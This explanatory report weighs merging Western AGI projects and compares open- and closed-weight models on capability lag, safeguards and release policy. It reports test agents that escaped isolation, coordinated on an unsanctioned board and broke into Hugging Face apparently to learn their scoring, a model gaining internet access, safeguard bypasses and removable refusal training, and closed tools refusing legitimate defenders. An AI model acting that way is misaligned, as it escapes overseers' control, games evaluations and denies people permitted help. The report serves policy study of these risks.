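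Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for merging Western AGI efforts into one project, probably with close ties to the US government. It tentatively concludes that a merger would be harmful overall, but stresses the uncertainty of this conclusion.

The main argument for merging is that rival companies have a reason to neglect safety to finish first. A single project would remove that pressure within the West, although its internal teams might still compete. Its effect on China is harder to predict. Combining all the chips could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to catch up.

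Whether a single project would be more secure than several is also uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Governments could instead require every company to meet the same high security standard.

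Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good products widely, and they employ people who can recognise a rival's mistakes. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. A single project would have fewer such critics and less reason to offer its best models to outsiders. Its leaders might secretly train the model to be loyal to them and use it to seize control of the country. The project's designers could build in checks and let several companies sell access, but a project with that much power might later ignore its own rules.

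One reply to the essay compares each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous balls. If *n* projects each have an independent chance *p* of producing a disastrous system, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. On those assumptions, a single project would be safer unless its risk was above 23 per cent. But companies copy one another's methods, so their risks are not independent, and losing outside critics could raise the risk of the project that remained.

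Another reader thought the essay had missed the most important consideration, that a merger would greatly slow progress. People who want more time for safety research would welcome the delay, while those who mainly want to stay ahead of China would not. A third reader doubted that anyone would manage such a large project competently.

Sharing control among governments answers part of Forethought's objection. In its treaty proposal, Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. The proposal's author tentatively favours an international project, but has become more hesitant since first writing it. If the United States held 52 per cent of the vote, much of the original concern would remain. However the governments share their votes, a monopoly still removes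 the rival laboratories whose staff could spot a problem.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests staying closer to the present system. Companies would continue to build AGI, but governments would set the rules and encourage people around the world to buy shares. This would not require a new international body. The plan would spread profits more widely than control, since a foreign shareholder would have little power to stop an export order like the one against Anthropic.

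### What governments did in 2026

No government appears to have adopted any of the five plans by early December 2026. Forethought said in January that it did not intend to continue most of its work on an international project.

The planned European Future AI Lab comes closest to these proposals, but its starting budget of just over €1 billion is about 3 per cent of what Petropoulos and colleagues consider necessary. If costs rise as Abecassis and colleagues expect, the budget would cover less than half of one leading training run in 2027, when the lab is due to open.

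The United States has offered allies less than any of these plans would, because Lutnick's proposal for "trusted partners" included no shared ownership or votes. South Korea, which both Airbus for AI and Intelsat for AGI would include as a member, is preparing its own frontier programme, with a proposed budget about three times the European lab's.

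## Capability and safety when weights are released or withheld

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until someone else publishes an equally good model. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on a general index. In October, the gap in hacking ability was six or seven months. Fully open models from consortia are much further behind, and openness is only part of the reason.

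### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers calculate an open-weight model's lag by finding the date when a closed model first reached the same score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

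The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Lags quoted just after a major open-weight release therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and recalculates the scores many times from resampled results to allow for chance. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, which gives an average lag of four months. With the same data, the average lag is six months if the open model's score has to be higher outright.

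Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, reported its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and AISI, its British counterpart, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed the next model, GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index that covers hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time.

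| Measure | Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Hacking, simulated company networks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
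| Hacking, combined index | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. Barry's later figure makes it less clear that they are still catching up.

Mozilla's figure is the easiest to translate into practical terms. The length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

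$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. If a closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model does the same for tasks of about seven hours. Someone who wants help with an hour's work may not notice the difference.

### Why benchmarks may mislead

Open-weight models tend to do better on public tests, whose questions their developers can study, than on private ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

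*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong covering 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Private tests are therefore a better guide for a buyer choosing between models, and tests on the buyer's own work are better still.

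Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score about 91 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging several years of models by one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects what was difficult when it was written.

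In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, projected from the trend on one popular index that the gap between open and closed models would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

All these comparisons leave out closed models that companies have not released. That makes little difference to a business choosing a product, but a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are should treat the published lag of open models behind closed ones as a minimum.

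### Where the consortium models stand

The most open models are largely missing from these rankings. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, Apertus, OLMo and K2 share first place with 89 points out of 100, but none has a score on the company's main capability index. The most open model with a score is one of Nvidia's Nemotron family, which shares less of its data. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* attributes the missing results to the lack of a public API. Epoch lists BLOOM's training compute but no capability score.

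A consortium model's lag therefore cannot be given in months on the same scale as Kimi's. The best substitute is the EuroLLM team's own tests. In general knowledge, both EuroLLM-22B and Apertus-70B scored far below Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, a medium-sized open-weight model from April 2025. These results are consistent with an estimate by the Swiss company Artificialy that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

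In EPFL's announcement of Apertus 1.5, by Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke (2026), Imanol Schlag says that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus leads in multilingual tests and EuroLLM leads in translation, but these strengths would also add little to their scores on an index built mainly from coding, science and office work.

### What causes the gap

Compute is the easiest cause to measure. The table combines Epoch's estimates with the figures given earlier for Prelude and Apertus.

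| Model | Training operations | Compared with Prelude |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 times |
| Prelude 9B, 2026 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 12 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 18 times |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 120 times |
| Grok 4, from xAI, 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 910 times |

Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Suppose that they are right, and that the Swiss team could train a larger model as efficiently as it trained Apertus, which took about 6 million chip-hours. A run the size of GPT-5's would then take

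$$\frac{6.6 \times 10^{25}}{6.7 \times 10^{24}} \times 6\ \text{million} \approx 59\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

The Swiss AI Initiative gets 10 million chip-hours a year, so the training run would take it nearly six years, even if it spent no chip-hours on experiments. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 45 years. A consortium with this kind of award cannot match a leading company on compute.

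Yet compute does not explain why Apertus trails the best Chinese models. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, published in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than for Apertus. It scored 146 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5's 150. Alibaba trained Qwen-3-32B, which has about 33 billion weights, on about 36 trillion tokens. That took 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly the same as for Apertus, but Qwen-3-32B scored 16 points higher than Apertus in general knowledge and 30 points higher in coding.

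Data and post-training are more likely explanations. The Apertus team drew about 40 per cent of its training tokens from languages other than English, while most of the tests measure English, mathematics and code. It also removed text whose owners had opted out. Alibaba has not said exactly what it trained on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead comes from better filtering, synthetic examples or text that the Swiss team would have refused to use. Chinese companies have also had more practice at post-training, and can train their models on the answers of stronger closed models.

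A large staff helps but is evidently not essential. South Korea's tiny Motif team beat much larger rivals on the main benchmark of the national contest. Its computing also cost less than half the lowest estimate for Apertus. But Motif was working almost a year after Apertus, when more was publicly known about how to train such models, and it could concentrate on abilities that the contest measured.

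The number of partners seems to affect the schedule more than the quality. OpenEuroLLM's 20 members took longer than EuroLLM's 13 institutions to produce a model trained with similar compute, but Apertus had only two main institutions and still performed well below Qwen. The projects are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to estimate the effect of adding a partner.

Openness itself probably reduces capability less than the rankings suggest. On the EuroLLM team's tests, OLMo-3.1-32B, a fully open model from a single American institute, came within four points of Qwen in general knowledge and beat it in coding by more than 12. A fully open developer does have to give up some data, and publishing weights sacrifices some revenue that could pay for the next model. But much of the link between closed weights and capability exists because companies with frontier models have more to lose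 by giving them away.

### The safety case against release

A company that runs a closed model can correct a mistake for everyone at once, whereas users of published weights can keep the old version after the developer issues a corrected one. This matters because developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it. Better software and further training can bring out abilities that the original tests missed, so developers deciding whether to publish have to allow for abilities nobody has yet seen.

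Closed developers also rely on several layers of protection. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth, but reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts can still get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success. A company that monitors accounts may notice the failed attempts, whereas an attacker with a private copy of the model can keep trying unobserved.

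Once the weights are published, the only safeguards left are those built into the model, and AISI says that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Its tests of open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software. CAISI used only prompts to try to get the model to comply, so it considers these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

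Misuse is also harder to trace with open-weight models, a problem the 2026 edition of the safety report singles out, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The problem is smaller for a model as large as Kimi K3, because most people have to use it through a hosting company, which could keep records. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less.

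Epoch also showed the practical danger in October. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to produce working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might do the same, but its developer could block the user. Low prices add to the concern. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

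Researchers are trying to build safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are released. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models given safeguards after training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

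Filtering works best when a danger depends on specialised knowledge that a model can do without. Hacking ability would be harder to remove without making the model worse at programming. The method also requires control over pretraining, so OpenEuroLLM or the Swiss team could use it but a project that adapts Qwen could not.

### What closed control achieved in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had helped to start BigScience. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

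OpenAI had not published these models' weights. Withholding weights makes it harder for outsiders to misuse a model, but does not stop the developer's own copies from causing damage. A developer that intended to publish its model could have had the same accident before release, so the incident shows the danger of poor containment more than a fault in either policy on weights.

Closed control was more useful in the autumn, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI could pause all this work because the models were on computers it controlled. If others had held the weights,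 OpenAI could not have stopped their work.

Anthropic used the same power to switch Fable off worldwide in June to comply with the US export order. Many foreign customers saw this as a threat to them rather than a protection.

### The case for release

During the July break-in, in which closed models did the damage, Hugging Face needed AI to work out what the attackers had done. Closed tools blocked the analysis because they could not tell defenders from attackers, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions, which helped it contain the intrusion.

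SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July with cloud, software and security companies. The alliance wants defenders to have advanced tools that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the first contribution, Nvidia's NOOA, which is free software that makes AI agents easier to test and trace. The Hugging Face example is still relevant despite Nvidia's commercial interest in open models, but it is better evidence that defenders need a capable model of their own than that everyone should have one.

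An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August says that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It also says that open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as open-source software lets many programmers look for bugs.

The comparison with software is only partly convincing, because nobody can read weights line by line. Researchers must infer what a model has learned, which is much easier when they also know the training data. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The argument that openness allows inspection therefore applies more strongly to Apertus and OLMo than to Kimi or DeepSeek. Weights alone still make some safety research possible, including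 work by AISI staff.

Releasing weights also protects users from a supplier that withdraws its model, and it spreads power more widely. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists distrust of concentrated power among the main reasons people want open models, and asks how anyone could trust one group to govern the technology safely. Publishing weights partly addresses this concern by letting many organisations use and change a model, but those with the chips keep the ability to build the next one, and much of the power with it.

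### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already pose. If a model's weights would help a criminal write malicious code, but three published models would help just as much, releasing the weights adds little risk. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it pointed out that weaker models could do what the reported bypass had allowed Fable to do.

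The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3's weights depends on whether the model is compared with closed models or with other open-weight ones. When Z.ai finished GLM-5.3, closed models had been as good at hacking for six months or more. But their developers could filter requests and ban users, so the published weights would still have helped a criminal who had failed to get past those controls. GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model, and most of the marginal risk from a given level of ability comes from the first model to make it freely available.

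By this standard, releasing today's consortium models is easy to defend. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download Kimi or GLM, which are far better at programming than Apertus, Prelude or EuroLLM. Releasing the three consortium models adds almost nothing to the risk of hacking, and withholding them would deprive researchers and public bodies of models whose training data they can check. A project could still raise the risk in a narrow field by training on unusual material, so the Genesis Mission's science models need their own tests even if they are weaker overall.

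Judging releases by marginal risk can justify a long series of small increases in risk. If each developer compares its model only with the last one published, every release may look harmless even though the total increase over two years is large. Regulators could reduce this problem by also comparing each model with those available at a fixed date, and by checking whether defences have improved as quickly as attacks.

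### Delayed release and vetted access

*Beyond the binary*, by CFG, the think tank behind the CERN for AI proposal, argues against treating open and closed as the only choices. The simplest alternative is to delay releasing the weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It tested the model with vetted security partners during that time, then published the weights.

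A two-week delay adds only about 7 per cent to the six or seven months defenders had already had since closed models reached that level. That is enough time to fix some of the flaws the partners found, but not to get millions of users to update their software. Epoch's Firefox test, published two months after the weights were released, shows how much of the danger remained. A delay helps most when developers share the model with defenders immediately and base the length of the delay on how fast those defenders can repair their systems.

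OpenAI and Anthropic do not plan to publish their strongest models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that they require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. Registration lets trusted defenders work without the filters that hampered Hugging Face, and the companies can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. But the companies also decide who counts as trusted, and foreign agencies and small charities may find it hard to qualify. Soon after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which does not, shares his concern.

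A developer can also give a vetted group the weights themselves. The group can run the model privately and study it in depth, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft or leaks. For research that does not need a copy, the developer can let outsiders examine the weights on its own computers.

A consortium could combine these methods in stages. It might first offer the model through a monitored service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them if tests found no serious new danger or once other open-weight models had matched the model's abilities. The partners would have to agree beforehand on who could halt the process, because publication cannot be reversed. A consortium that reached the frontier would have much better reason to use this procedure than one with a model at the level of Prelude, for which it would cause delay with almost no gain in safety.
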